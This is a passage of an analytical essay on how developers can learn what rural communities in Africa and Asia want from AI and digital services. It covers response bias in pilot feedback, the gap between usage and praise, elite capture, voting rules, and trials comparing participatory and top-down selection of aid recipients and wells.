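Dittoh and colleagues expected a positive impression because farmers were involved in the design. They also count the positive feedback as evidence that their method works. The feedback supports that conclusion only to the extent that a worse service would have received less praise.

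Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service people will go on to use gets unanimous praise in 90 percent of pilots, and a service they will soon forget gets it in 60 percent. If the two were equally likely beforehand, unanimous praise raises the chance of real use from 50 percent to 60 percent, or 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6). The praise is some evidence that people will use the service, but much weaker evidence than "100 percent positive" suggests.

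The pilot shows that farmers could follow a spoken forecast in Gurune and think of a use for it, but not how many would still call after a month of the rainy season or whether they would have preferred a service about animal health. The 90 percent figure is the farmers' prediction of their own behaviour, and Dittoh and colleagues report no later count of calls to compare it with. Dividing the figure by 2.5 or 5 would not correct it, because those ratios come from a choice between two videos. The farmers who raised the cost of calling probably meant it, since politeness would have led them to keep quiet about it.

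More recent approval figures from Ghana have similar problems. *Pezego-HITL* (2026) presents an AI crop adviser whose drafts an agricultural officer checks. In a questionnaire of 36 farmers, most estimated that it had saved most of their crop yields. They also strongly agreed that the officer's check increased their trust. The paper takes this as proof that fully automated advice is less credible, but almost anyone would agree with that questionnaire statement. CCAFS's *Mobile phones help Northern Ghana's farming families beat climate change* reports that about 97 percent of farmers were willing to pay for climate information, though saying so is much easier than paying.

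### What demonstrations suggest

Demonstrating a technology before asking people what they need can influence their answers. If the developers in Bamako had brought a solar pump instead of a weather station, somebody would probably have asked for pumps. The residents of Guabuliga had heard only a general overview when they chose climate information, so their choice is better evidence of what they wanted to know.

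People also find it hard to imagine what an AI system could do. In *We Are Tired of Explaining*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026) showed 20 community health workers in rural Rajasthan, India, a chatbot that plays a woman with doubts about family planning, so that the workers could practise difficult conversations. Two workers wanted to play its voice to reluctant relatives, and two wanted to ask it clinical questions. These are sensible ideas for a machine that talks, but using it with real families would require medical checks and safeguards that a practice tool doesn't need.

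People find it even harder to imagine what AI will get wrong. Sehgal and colleagues cite earlier studies in which such workers treated AI output as infallible, and a smooth demonstration can only strengthen this belief. *ASHABot* (2024) describes a trial of a WhatsApp chatbot for health workers in the same state, including an error that workshop participants would have been unlikely to predict. The software transcribed a question about a baby's slow breathing as one about a baby's "slow mother-in-law", because the Hindi words *saans* and *saas* sound alike. The chatbot detected a likely mistake and answered the intended question, but a less capable one might not have. Developers could include a few such errors in their demonstrations and ask people what they would do next.

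Still, Bon and colleagues had a good reason to use demonstrations, because many people would otherwise have nothing to choose between. Even without a demonstration, the technologies that happened to have reached the village would influence a farmer's answer.

But this reason supports showing people several different options, including some without a computer, such as a rain gauge or a radio programme. It also doesn't require the demonstration to come first, as it did in Bamako. Developers can ask farmers to list their problems before and after the demonstration, then compare the lists. New items on the second list may reflect real discoveries or just politeness, and the developers will have to watch what people do to find out which.

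### From approval to use

The trial of the WhatsApp chatbot ran from May to August 2024 with 20 health workers and 15 of their supervisors. When the chatbot asked whether an answer had been helpful, 95.7 percent of the replies were yes. The workers sent 1,761 messages in 107 days, but one of them sent 555 and two sent none. More than half the messages were taps on questions the chatbot had suggested. A field worker phoned participants regularly to help and encourage them, so the trial cannot show how much they would have used the chatbot without those calls.

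The supervisors' behaviour is more informative. All 15 had agreed to take part, and their job was to answer questions the chatbot could not. It sent them 6,915 requests, and they accepted 1,491, or about 22 percent. The chatbot needed matching answers from at least three supervisors before it replied to a health worker, and it got them for only 19 questions.

In 2026, Sehgal and colleagues found a sharper contrast between praise and use, although for two different tools. Of the 16 workers who completed a conversation with the new practice chatbot, 14 praised its realism or ease of use. Nineteen of the 20 workers had heard of ASHA Saheli, an existing WhatsApp chatbot that answers clinical questions, but none had used it in the past month. The researchers warn that novelty and response bias may have inflated the praise for the practice chatbot.

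Farmers' use of AI advice also falls well short of their approval. 60 Decibels' *Smallholder farmers are following AI recommendations* (2025) presents a survey of 450 Kenyan users of FarmerChat, an AI adviser from the non-profit Digital Green. Ninety-nine percent called its recommendations trustworthy, but seven in ten said they had applied some in the past 30 days. 60 Decibels sampled only people who had used FarmerChat at least once that year.

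Digital Green's *FarmerChat V2 is here, and farmers are asking more than ever* (2026) reports that only 37.7 percent of Kenyans who opened the old version of the FarmerChat app went on to ask a question. Of the most active Kenyan users, 8.7 percent were still using it in the tenth week. The new version raised these figures to 55.8 and 14.8 percent, although elsewhere the article gives the second as more than one in five. Some who left may have been satisfied, since a farmer with one sick crop may need only one answer.

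*Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (2025) compares what teachers in Sierra Leone said about a chatbot with records of their use. 77.4 percent of teachers reported consulting it for information about teaching, but the median teacher used it only once a month. The records are also incomplete, because 40 percent of teachers said they had lent their phones to colleagues who wanted to use the chatbot.

People may want a service but rarely use it. When Sehgal and colleagues asked one worker when she had last used the chatbot ASHA Saheli, she described how overloaded she was. Another said that she and her colleagues could not afford to use WhatsApp to pass information on. A team that looked only at usage records might abandon the chatbot, when less paperwork or free data would have helped more.

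If developers treat use of a tool as evidence of what people want, they give more weight to people who find it easy to use. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), hospital patients could use a free chatbot before seeing a doctor, and did so before 998 of 5,828 visits (17.1 percent). Men, younger patients and people with jobs were more likely to use it, but that doesn't mean they needed it more.

### Better ways to ask

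Developers can show people rival prototypes instead of a single design. In *Getting the Right Design and the Design Right*, Tohidi, Buxton and colleagues asked 48 students and recent graduates in Toronto to try paper models of a home heating control. Thirty-six people saw one design each, and 12 saw all three. On a ten-point scale, the average rating of a design with dials was 9.08 when people saw it alone and 8.13 when they saw it with the others. The average for a design with sliders fell from 7.92 to 6.89. The third design's average fell by less, and that drop may have been due to chance. None of the 36 people who saw one design rejected it, but three of the 12 who saw all three rejected one.

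Showing people alternatives probably makes it easier for them to criticise a design without disappointing the people who made it, but those who saw three designs did not make more substantial suggestions for improvement. Comparison therefore helps people choose between the designers' ideas more than it helps them come up with their own. It also doesn't work if the interviewer has a favourite, since the men in Bangalore were swayed even though they were comparing two videos.

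Neutral interviewers seem to help more than local ones. Among the drivers, 54 percent chose the worse video when the foreigner interviewed them, 36 percent when the local interviewer did, and only 8 percent when nobody claimed the video. But appearing neutral is hard in a village where everyone saw who brought the equipment. The team in Rajasthan was Indian and spoke Hindi, yet several health workers seemed to think it was assessing them for the government. An outside firm can do the interviews, as 60 Decibels did for FarmerChat, though Digital Green supplied the list of people to call.

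Dell and colleagues also recommend asking for facts rather than opinions. 60 Decibels reminded farmers of their last three questions to FarmerChat and asked what they had done about them. About two-thirds said they had acted on an answer, and 80 percent of those described something that at least partly matched the advice. That group is roughly half of the farmers, compared with the seven in ten who said they had applied recommendations. Specific questions can also reveal problems when users approve of a service overall. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026) describes a survey of more than 800 users of AI farming advice in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. Farmers seemed satisfied overall, but 33 percent said the information was not easy to understand.

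Even people's answers to factual questions can differ from what they do. Before the interviews in Rajasthan, a woman posing as a client phoned each health worker and asked for advice. One worker told her twice that another pregnancy soon after a birth would do no harm, but later explained the risks correctly to the interviewer. The researchers asked for consent only after the call, and they could lose a community's trust if they used such deception often.

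Of these remedies, observing what people do for several months has the best support, provided that the encouragement to use the tool stops at some point. *Designing Around Stigma* (2026), a study of a menstrual health chatbot, acknowledges that curiosity may have shaped how people used it and that the trial was too short to show whether they would stop. Keen users can also make a tool look more effective than it is. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that early adopters tend to be more skilled or motivated than other people. Trials that offer the tool to a random group avoid this problem. *The impact of digital agricultural extension service* (Cole, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) reports such a trial of phone-based advice with 13,675 Indian rice farmers. It measured the results by survey and also by remote sensing, which the farmers'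 politeness could not affect.

Two projects on FarmerChat may soon allow a closer comparison of opinions and behaviour. Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services* describes tests in India and Kenya that combine workshops and surveys with usage records, but the tests' official results are not yet out. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* is a randomised trial in 600 Kenyan villages that runs until March 2027.

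Asking people to pay is a stricter test than asking whether they would, but none of these studies reports what happened when farmers had to pay for advice. Whether people pay also depends on how much money they have. Developers could instead offer each farmer a choice between a month of the service and the same value in cash, although a family short of food would sensibly take the cash. They could also ask farmers to give time, such as by recording the rainfall every morning for two weeks, but this would favour people with time to spare.

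The evidence for making refusal easy is indirect but fairly convincing. The supervisors in Rajasthan could turn down a request by ignoring a message, and they ignored most of them. They would probably have found it much harder to refuse a researcher in person. Workshops could use secret ballots and put "none of these" on every list of options. People also need to know that refusing will not lose them anything else. The farmers who tried Mr. Meteo had also come to have their animals tagged, and some may have wondered whether criticising Mr. Meteo would affect the tagging.

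## Who speaks for the community?

Secret ballots and neutral interviewers help only the people who attend. Each farmer at the first Bamako workshop stood in for about 2,700 members of AOPP, the Malian farmers' organisation, and some of those members might have asked for something else.

### Different interests in one village

A service that maps water and pasture would help herders find grazing, but a farmer whose millet lies between the herd and the water might not want them to have it. A migrant who farms a borrowed plot could use a rainfall forecast, but may object to any system that records who farms which land. A chief may gain standing from having any project in the village, and care less about which one it is. Many people belong to more than one of these groups, such as a woman who keeps goats and moved to the village when she married.

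Core Stack's *Towards Effective and Equitable Natural Resource Management* (2026) describes a conflict in an Indian village where fifteen landowning households had adequate water supplies, while five migrant households had no clean drinking water. If each household had cast one vote on what the village needed most, the migrants could easily have lost.

People can speak for others on different grounds. An elected officer of a farmers' organisation speaks for its members because they chose her and can vote her out. A chief's authority comes from custom. An NGO worker may understand farmers' problems very well, but no farmer gave him the job. A woman at a workshop has a lot in common with the women who stayed at home, but she may not know what they would have said. It also matters what people can do if their spokesperson gets it wrong, since villagers have little power over an NGO worker whose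 salary comes from abroad.

### How participants are found

*RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 AI projects, most of them in richer countries, to find out how they recruited participants. The projects mostly recruited people who would use the system or who would supply and label its data. Some deliberately left out other people the system would affect. For example, the designers of a tool for health workers did not include patients, who were harder to involve and less directly connected with the tool.

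Researchers usually did the recruiting, most often through an organisation that already knew the people they wanted. The five researchers whom Kim and colleagues interviewed said such organisations have people's trust and can handle the logistics, which many computer scientists have never learned to do. All five also relied heavily on personal contacts. Approaching strangers often failed. One interviewee's colleague emailed dozens of local non-profits without finding a partner. Another interviewee kept trying anyway, because the alternative was "just talking to the same people with the same interests".

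One researcher left out a whole group because ethics approval and other paperwork could have added years to the project. The researcher later thought that even a small, biased sample would have been better than none. That seems right if the aim is to discover problems, since one herder can reveal that a planned service ignores herders. But such a sample would be a poor basis for estimating how many herders want something else.

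The West African projects recruited in a similar way, through AOPP, Sahel Eco and Réseau MARP, which could reach farmers whom a university in Amsterdam could not have found. But a farmers' organisation will mostly bring farmers, so a team that also wants to hear from herders has to recruit them another way. Kim and colleagues recommend recording which contacts led to which participants, and who refused or never replied. A group that stays away may distrust the researchers, and readers can't learn this from a published list of participants.

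### What brokers do with people's answers

In *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) call the people who organise this work "participation brokers". Brokers decide who takes part and in what, then turn the participants' contributions into something a model can use. Cooper and Zafiroglu interviewed 18 of them, half working on projects in the United States and the rest in Europe, Oceania, Latin America, South Asia and Africa.

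Most brokers started with the intended users, such as doctors who would use a diagnostic tool. They found it much harder to involve people the system would affect indirectly. One said that medicine was "nowhere near having patients participate in algorithm development". Others doubted whether such people needed to take part at all.

Some of what participants say never reaches the model. A classification model needs examples sorted into fixed categories, and the brokers usually had the power to choose those categories. Several brokers reported that participants became frustrated when a conversation about their problems narrowed to data formats. For example, a herder might explain that the grass around a well is good, but that farmers there drive his animals away. If the map has only two labels, "pasture" and "no pasture", the broker has to pick one, and either would mislead other herders.

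Participants had more influence over testing. Most brokers thought building the model was the hardest stage to open to participants, because it requires technical skill. Some also thought it mattered less than the input data or the checks on the output. In several projects in poorer countries, local experts could judge whether a model was good enough to use. The power to reject a finished model matters a lot, but by that stage someone else has usually chosen the problem it is meant to solve.

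Cooper and Zafiroglu looked for projects with a reputation for collaboration and heard only from the brokers. Teams on ordinary projects probably listen less, and participants might describe even the selected projects less favourably than the brokers did.

Some brokers preferred to work with an existing organisation instead of forming a new group, because it could stand up to them better than scattered individuals. But such an organisation already has leaders, who may use the project for their own benefit.

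### How much do local leaders take?

Elite capture is the diversion of a programme's decisions or benefits to the more powerful members of a community. Fear of it has led many village development programmes to bypass local leaders and let residents decide directly. In *Does Elite Capture Matter?*, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) measured how much leaders took from welfare programmes in 400 Indonesian villages. They counted a household as elite if at least two surveyed residents said it was a leader's household or related to one. They then compared elite households with others at the same level of consumption.

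Officials and their relatives were 8 percentage points more likely than equally well-off neighbours to have free health insurance meant for the poor, 5 points more likely to have received cash and 3 points more likely to get subsidised rice. But informal leaders, such as teachers and religious figures, were 6 to 7 points less likely than their neighbours to receive these benefits.

The researchers also ran an experiment with a new cash programme. In half of the villages, the government chose the recipients with its usual test, based on things like household assets. In the other half, a meeting ranked households by poverty. Some of these meetings were open to the whole community, and others only to local leaders. The study found no clear difference between open and closed meetings, and leaders and their relatives gained no advantage under any arrangement. One possible reason is that the programme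 reached only about 12 percent of households, and a village head is unlikely to pass as one of the poorest people in the village.

Even where capture occurred, it cost the poor little. Elite households made up about 15 percent of the population and were only 9 percent richer than the rest. For health insurance, which 42 percent of households had, Alatas and colleagues estimated the effect as follows:

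0.15 × (0.08 / 0.42) × 0.09 ≈ 0.003

With capture, the average recipient was about 0.3 percent richer than without it. The researchers estimated that better information about who was poor would improve welfare more than 20 times as much as eliminating capture.

This is a good reason not to exclude leaders from a workshop automatically, especially if they know who needs help. It is weaker evidence about the choice of a technology. Rice and cash are useful to everyone, so a leader who takes some leaves a little less for others. If leaders choose a seed market over an animal health service, herders may get nothing at all, even if nobody steals anything. In other places, leaders may also be much more than 9 percent richer than their neighbours.

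In an earlier version of the paper, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2013) found that capture happened when officials handed out the benefits, not when they drew up the lists of recipients. The equivalent in a phone service is when somebody takes charge of the phone. In the Sumbala project, each women's cooperative received a single smartphone, and even a perfectly fair design workshop would not have settled who kept it.

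### Commons Connect and the village wells

Commons Connect is an app that helps Indian villages plan wells, farm ponds and small dams. Its makers, a non-profit based at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, wanted to make the distribution of these works fairer. They had seen village assemblies that never met or that a few powerful people dominated. The app works in four steps:

1. Machine-learning software analyses satellite and environmental data to map water, crops and changes in the landscape.
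2. Residents called landscape stewards visit each settlement and add what a satellite cannot see, such as who owns a well, which households may use it and what caste they belong to.
3. Villagers discuss the combined map and agree on requests.
4. The app compiles the requests into a report, which goes to the village council and then to higher levels of local government for approval.

*Materialising Equity in Community-Centric AI Tools* (Ganapathy, Heeks and Iazzolino, 2026) reports signs that more people were being heard during pilots of the app in 2025. Villages used to hold one meeting in one place, and lower-caste families living as much as 2.5 kilometres away often did not come. During the pilots, the stewards went to them. The maps also made inequality harder to ignore. One steward described comparing a settlement's wells by caste and finding two for the most marginalised groups and ten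 for a better-placed one.

Ganapathy and colleagues did not measure who received new wells or ponds, so they could not establish whether poorer residents got more water. They acknowledge that their findings are not conclusive evidence of greater equity. Of the 58 people they spoke to, 25 were ordinary community members. The others were stewards, who tend to be better educated than their neighbours, or staff of the organisations running the pilots. Staff of the partner NGOs also arranged the visits and sat in on all seven group discussions, so villagers had good reason to avoid criticising the app.

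In June 2026, Core Stack, the platform that Commons Connect belongs to, published figures on how far the plans had got:

| Stage | Villages or plans |
|---|---|
| Villages adopting the app | 1,460 |
| Plans drawn up | 480 |
| Plans submitted to the village assembly | 327 |
| Plans with approved requests | 100 |

An approved request for a well does not mean the well was built, and Core Stack gives no count of finished works or of the households that use them. It reports that 60 percent of the organisations had seen more women take part. But only 40 percent of stewards said they had considered equity in their planning, a modest share for an app whose purpose is fairness.

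The app also gives its users a new kind of authority. Core Stack quotes an NGO coordinator who was pleased that it shows when a site is unsuitable for a well that villagers have requested. Ganapathy and colleagues worry that officials could use such technical advice to reject genuine needs. Both views are reasonable, because the app can prevent a useless well from being dug, but its map can also be wrong. One steward estimated the map's error at 10 to 20 percent and said that the team followed the villagers when they disagreed with the map. However, the final report existed only in English at the time of the study, so residents who could not read English could not check for themselves what it requested in their name.

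Most of the benefit seems to have come from the settlement visits, which would have been possible without AI. The satellite maps may have made the visits more productive by giving people something specific to correct.

### Fifteen people and three possible winners

Even if everyone is present and speaks freely, somebody still has to turn their wishes into one decision. In a hypothetical workshop, 15 people rank three possible services: weather forecasts (W), a seed market (S) and animal health advice (A).

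- Six people rank them W, S, A.
- Five people rank them A, S, W.
- Four people rank them S, A, W.

If the workshop counts only first choices, weather wins with 6, ahead of animal health with 5 and the seed market with 4.

A runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first choices, here the seed market. Its four supporters prefer animal health to weather, so animal health wins by 9 votes (5 + 4) to 6.

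In a points count, each person gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and 0 to their third:

- Weather: (6 × 2) + (5 × 0) + (4 × 0) = 12
- Seed market: (6 × 1) + (5 × 1) + (4 × 2) = 19
- Animal health: (6 × 0) + (5 × 2) + (4 × 1) = 14

The seed market wins. It also wins if the workshop compares the services in pairs, beating weather by 5 + 4 = 9 votes to 6 and animal health by 6 + 4 = 10 votes to 5.

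| Rule | Weather | Seed market | Animal health | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choices | 6 | 4 | 5 | Weather |
| Runoff | 6 | out | 9 | Animal health |
| Points | 12 | 19 | 14 | Seed market |
| Pairs won | 0 | 2 | 1 | Seed market |

People's preferences are the same in every count, but the results differ because each rule favours something different. Counting first choices selects weather, the largest bloc's favourite, even though nine of the 15 people like it least. A runoff prevents that result, but it eliminates the only service that nobody ranks last. The points count and the pairwise comparison favour a service that most people find acceptable.

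The seed market is probably the best choice for a service that everyone has to share. But if a false start to the rains would ruin the six people who want forecasts, and the others have only mild preferences, weather might be the better choice. None of the four rules would show this, because rankings don't measure how much each person stands to lose. Whoever picks the rule therefore has to make a value judgment about what matters most.

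The list of options can matter as much as the rule. Suppose the organisers split animal health into two services, one for cattle and one for poultry, and everyone ranks cattle just above poultry. With 3, 2, 1 and 0 points for the four places, the seed market gets (6 × 2) + (5 × 1) + (4 × 3) = 29 points, and cattle health gets (6 × 1) + (5 × 3) + (4 × 2) = 29. The seed market loses its five-point lead over animal health, although nobody's view of either has changed. Recruitment matters too. If two more people who wanted animal health had come, it would have had seven first choices and beaten weather on a count of first choices alone.

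### An algorithm that votes for people

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes an early system that learns each participant's preferences and votes on their behalf. The researchers worked with 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh that passes surplus food from shops and other donors to charities. Its staff chose a charity for each donation, often the most convenient one, and 20 percent of the charities received 70 percent of the donations. The organisation wanted to give more to those in need without making its volunteer drivers travel much further.

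The system had 23 participants, who were staff, volunteers, donors and people from the charities. It worked like this:

1. Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two charities should get a donation. The charities differed in things like driving time, local poverty and how recently they had received food.
2. Software estimated how much weight the person gave to each factor. It could then score any charity by multiplying each factor by its weight and adding up the results. Participants could also write their own scoring rule, and those who finished the study kept whichever version they thought represented them better.
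3. For every new donation, each participant's model ranked all the available charities.
4. The system combined the rankings with a points count, known as the Borda rule. If there were *m* charities, the one in position *k* on a list received *m* − *k* points.
5. A staff member saw the top twelve charities and made the final choice.

Participants were asked how much of the vote each group should have, and on average they gave 46 percent to the staff, 24 percent to the charities, 19 percent to the volunteers and 11 percent to the donors. There were three staff members and eight charity representatives, so each staff member had about 15 votes out of 100 and each charity representative had three. Most participants thought the staff deserved more influence because they knew the whole operation, but this weighting gave the organisation nearly half the votes on an algorithm meant to open up its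 decisions.

*WeBuildAI* reports a test on 1,760 past donations. The half of the charities that received least would have got about 20 percent of the donations, compared with 5 percent under the staff's decisions. More food would have gone to poorer areas, and the median trip would have fallen from 6.15 miles to 5.5. These results are encouraging, but they come from a simulation and do not show that the participants' views made the difference. The staff were busy and chose from memory, so a program written by one developer to favour poor and nearby charities might have done as well.

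The people who ate the food had no vote because the organisation had no contact details for them and, in the researchers' view, they knew too little about the deliveries to judge the trade-offs. Charity staff spoke for them instead. The participants had volunteered in response to an email. All but one were white, and 14 of the 16 who answered questions about their background had at least a bachelor's degree.

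The way the researchers asked also affected the answers. One staff member favoured poorer areas when she wrote her own rule, but gave more weight to driving time when she compared pairs of charities. She chose the model based on her comparisons because it was closer to how she worked in practice. Someone who wanted the organisation to change might have chosen the one based on the written rule.

*What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* uses the example of assigning students to schools to argue more broadly that methods based on individual preferences can hold back social justice, and that people need more expressive ways to take part. In Pittsburgh, participants could influence which charity received the bread, but they couldn't use their models to propose delivering it to people's homes.

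Such a system makes most sense for decisions that come up repeatedly, like which broken pump to repair next. A village choosing one service can hold a vote instead, and everyone can watch the count.

### Consensus, quotas, separate meetings and lotteries

Workshop participants could talk until everyone agrees instead of voting. The 15 people in the example might well settle on the seed market, since none of them ranks it last. But requiring consensus gives everyone a veto, which helps whoever is happy with things as they are. Men who want to keep control of the household phone can block a change by continuing to disagree. People with little standing may also be afraid to object in front of a chief, and others may then mistake their silence for agreement. Consensus is safer among people of similar rank, or after a secret ballot has shown how many object.

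Quotas guarantee that certain groups are present, but not that they can influence decisions. If women hold five of 15 seats, the men can still outvote them. For decisions that mainly affect women, such as who may use the phones, the organisers could also require a majority among the women. They would still have to decide which groups get a quota. A chief who fills the women's seats may choose his own relatives, so it would be better to let the women choose their representatives.

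Separate meetings make it easier for people to speak. The visits to outlying settlements in India provide some evidence for this, mostly from the people who organised them. A women's group can discuss who controls the phone without the men listening. But women differ in wealth and seniority, so one group may not be enough. Somebody then has to take the group's conclusions to the joint meeting, and a broker can lose them or tone them down. The group can reduce this risk by sending its own delegate and asking for a written or recorded reason whenever the joint meeting turns down one of its requests.

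Random selection takes the choice of participants away from brokers and chiefs, but it can miss small groups. If herders make up 10 percent of a large village, the chance that a random group of 15 includes none of them is 0.9 to the 15th power, or about 21 percent. Drawing lots separately among herders, farmers and other groups ensures that each is selected. This requires a list of residents, which is feasible, since Alatas and colleagues had surveyors do a census of one neighbourhood in each of their 400 villages. But the list may leave out seasonal migrants, and poor people may have to turn down an invitation if it costs them a day's earnings. Lee and colleagues paid their participants $10 an hour.

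Inviting everyone can raise attendance without clearly changing who benefits. In Indonesia, about 59 percent of households came to open meetings, compared with 15 percent when only leaders were invited, but opening the meetings made no clear difference to whether leaders' families received the money.

A workshop can combine these methods. Each group could meet separately, choose one delegate and draw the others by lot. The delegates could then rank the options in secret, and the organisers could count the ballots under several rules. If every rule gives the same winner, the choice of counting rule does not affect the result. If the winners differ, the delegates can discuss what each group stands to lose before they choose. This would take several more days than a single meeting, which is hard to justify for a small pilot but reasonable for a service that people will depend on for years. The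 organisers would also need to pick dates when herders are not away with their animals, so that they can attend.

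## Does participation give better results than top-down design?

Separate meetings, lotteries and secret ballots take up days that farmers and designers could spend on something else. Users may have a right to a say whatever the outcome, but experiments can test whether having a say also gets them a better service.

### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose a ministry's weather service fails in one district, while a service that farmers helped design succeeds in the next. The second service may have succeeded because its district had better phone coverage or because its designers had more money. To rule out such explanations, researchers have to give both approaches the same problem and budget, and assign villages to each at random.

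They also have to decide how to measure success before they see the results. Casey, Glennerster and Miguel did this in *Reshaping Institutions*, a 2012 study of a village development programme in Sierra Leone. In 2005 they agreed with the programme's staff on what it might change, and they filed the exact measures before analysing the final data. They show that otherwise they could have picked results from the same data to support two opposite conclusions about village institutions, both wrong.

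Software trials also have to separate the effect of the design method from the skill of the programmers. If researchers randomly assign 100 villages either a ministry's app or one that farmers helped to design, one app may do better only because its programmer was better. To compare the design methods, researchers would need many teams to build separate systems for the same purpose, and would have to choose at random which teams work with users. None of the AI projects described so far did this. The food-donation algorithm in Pittsburgh came closest, but its makers compared it with the staff's past decisions, not with an algorithm designed without participants.

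Village programmes are easier to study because each village can make its own decision about a well or a list of aid recipients. Even so, *When Does Community Participation in Decision-Making Improve Outcomes?* (Habib, Madajewicz and Tompsett, 2023) lists only four studies, on roads, aid and wells, that compare participatory and top-down versions of the same programme.

### Who counts as poor in Indonesia

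Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2012), in *Targeting the Poor*, worked with the Indonesian government in 640 villages, or more exactly in one neighbourhood of each. The government gave poor households a single payment of about $3, slightly more than a day's wage. It fixed the number of recipients in advance, and a draw assigned each village one of three ways to choose them:

- Formula: officials visited every household and recorded 49 things about it, such as the type of roof and whether it had a television. A formula estimated the household's consumption from these, and those with the lowest estimates got the money.
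- Meeting: a facilitator hung a string across the room and held up cards with the names of households. Residents discussed who was better off and placed each card between "poorest" and "most well-off".
- Both: a meeting ranked everyone, and officials then applied the formula to the households near the bottom and made the final choice.

Before any of this, a survey company measured consumption in a sample of households without mentioning the programme. The researchers counted an error whenever a household below about $2 a day per person (adjusted for local prices) got nothing, or a household above that line got the money. They also asked residents to rank their neighbours in private and to rate their own poverty. In the table, a match of 1 means two rankings were identical, and 0 means they were unrelated.

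| | Formula | Meeting | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households wrongly included or left out | 30% | 33% | 33% |
| Match with measured consumption | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Match with neighbours' private rankings | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Match with people's ratings of themselves | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Complaints in each village's suggestion box | 1.7 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Village heads who thought the method appropriate | 57% | 94% | 76% |
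| Cost per village, including residents' time | $153 | $110 | $213 |

By the government's measure, the formula was slightly more accurate, but the difference could be due to chance. Most of the meetings' extra mistakes involved households close to the poverty line, and the meetings were at least as good as the formula at identifying the very poorest. In a simulation by Alatas and colleagues, a larger programme paying about $10 a month reduced the share of people in poverty from 33.9 percent to 31.5 percent with the formula and to 32.0 percent with meetings.

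The villagers also defined poverty differently from the government. They considered widows poorer than other people with the same consumption, and generally gave more weight to a household's ability to earn. A widow who eats as well as her neighbours this month may be less likely to do so next year. Ignorance doesn't explain the difference, because the villagers' rankings contained correct information about consumption that the formula had missed. Which method is more accurate therefore depends on whose definition of poverty is used. A trial of AI designs would have the same problem if it judged a weather service by average error while farmers cared mostly about false starts to the rains.

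Residents were just as satisfied when only local leaders could attend the meetings. This was the rule in half of the villages that held meetings, where 18 percent of households took part, compared with 48 percent in the other half. Residents seem to have valued the list itself, or knowing that somebody local had drawn it up, more than attending themselves. Holding meetings in the afternoon brought in more women but didn't noticeably change the rankings.

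Combining the meeting with the formula cost the most and was no more accurate than the meeting alone. Village heads preferred the combination to the formula, but households in a follow-up survey did not. Designers who hold a workshop and then let experts revise its conclusions could see similar results.

Meetings also tired people. They lasted 1.7 hours on average, and residents' error rates were 5 to 10 percentage points lower for the first households they judged than for those in the second half. Adding more rounds of discussion to a workshop may therefore lead to worse decisions at the end of the day than at the beginning.

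Poor people can also take part by nominating themselves. Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues tested this in about 600 villages for a later report, also called *Targeting the poor*. Letting households apply for themselves reached poorer people than the formula did and cost less to administer. Households also didn't have to attend a ranking meeting or trust their neighbours' opinions of them.

### The same question in Niger

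Premand and Schnitzer (2018), in *Efficiency, Legitimacy and Impacts of Targeting Methods*, ran a similar experiment in 318 villages in Niger, where a national programme paid selected households about $20 a month for two years. Some villages selected households using a formula for poverty, and others used a formula for the risk of hunger. In the rest, residents formed three committees of five people each: one of leaders, one of women who were not leaders, and one of other men and women. Each committee ranked the households separately, and the programme averaged the three rankings.

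Of the households the poverty formula selected, 93 percent were below the national poverty line, compared with 85 percent of those the committees selected. The poverty rate among the households the committees turned down was also 85 percent, so by this measure random selection would have worked as well. The committees did select households with fewer animals, fewer possessions and less stored food, so they were not choosing at random. But unlike in Indonesia, the formula agreed with the villagers' private opinions of who was poor about as well as the committees did.

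The villagers did not prefer the committees either. Nearly nine in ten people were satisfied, whichever method their village had used, and those who received nothing were slightly more willing to see a formula used again than a committee. Almost half of the people surveyed thought that committee members might try to benefit themselves. The leaders' committee was in fact 14 percentage points more likely to choose its own members than similar households, and the mixed committee 20 points more likely. The women's committee showed no clear bias of this kind. Averaging the three lists reduced the members' advantage to about 8 points. It also helped households that few people knew, which a single committee tended to overlook.

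Premand and Schnitzer suggest that this favouritism and the gaps in local knowledge help explain why the results differ from Indonesia's, along with possible differences in trust, inequality and how officials explained the methods. The size of the payment may matter too, since people have much more reason to cheat for $480 over two years than for $3. If so, a small pilot could make a community process look fairer than it would be once the service was worth more to people.

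In both countries, the choice of method made less difference than the amount of debate about it might suggest. Niger's programme could pay about 43 percent of households in places where 85 percent were poor. Even a perfect method would have left out roughly half of the poor (1 − 43/85 = 49 percent), and more money would have helped them more than a better way of choosing.

### Three ways to place a well

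The clearest result in favour of participation comes from two regions of rural Bangladesh, where arsenic contaminates most wells. An experienced Bangladeshi organisation, the NGO Forum for Public Health, offered each village up to three safe wells if the residents paid about 15 percent of the cost. The villages differed in how they made the other decisions, above all where to put the wells:

- In top-down villages, the NGO's staff gathered information from residents and then chose the sites themselves.
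- In unregulated villages, residents had up to two weeks to decide in any way they liked.
- In regulated villages, residents decided at a meeting that had to include women and poor people, and everyone there had to agree.

In one experiment, leaving decisions to residents increased the use of safe water by about 80 percent more than the top-down approach did, but only where the process limited the influence of powerful residents. This result, published in 2021, is listed in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists register their experiments. An earlier draft, *Community Participation in Decision-Making* (Madajewicz, Tompsett and Habib, 2017), reports increases of 14 percentage points in top-down villages, 15 in villages where residents decided without such limits, and 26 in villages with them.

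The draft explains how this came about. The staff preferred to put wells on public land so that no rich family could take them over, but villages had little public land, so people often had to walk further. In unregulated villages a few influential people usually made the decisions, and often one of them paid the residents' whole share. Residents who had paid nothing felt uncomfortable fetching water there. In regulated villages people bargained, agreeing to a well on private land if the owner was known for letting others in or promised to do so. Some residents also gained access to older wells, probably because the owners needed their consent for a new one.

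The influential families wanted a new well and needed consensus to get it, so poorer residents could ask for something in return for their consent. In this case, the need for consensus did not simply protect the status quo.

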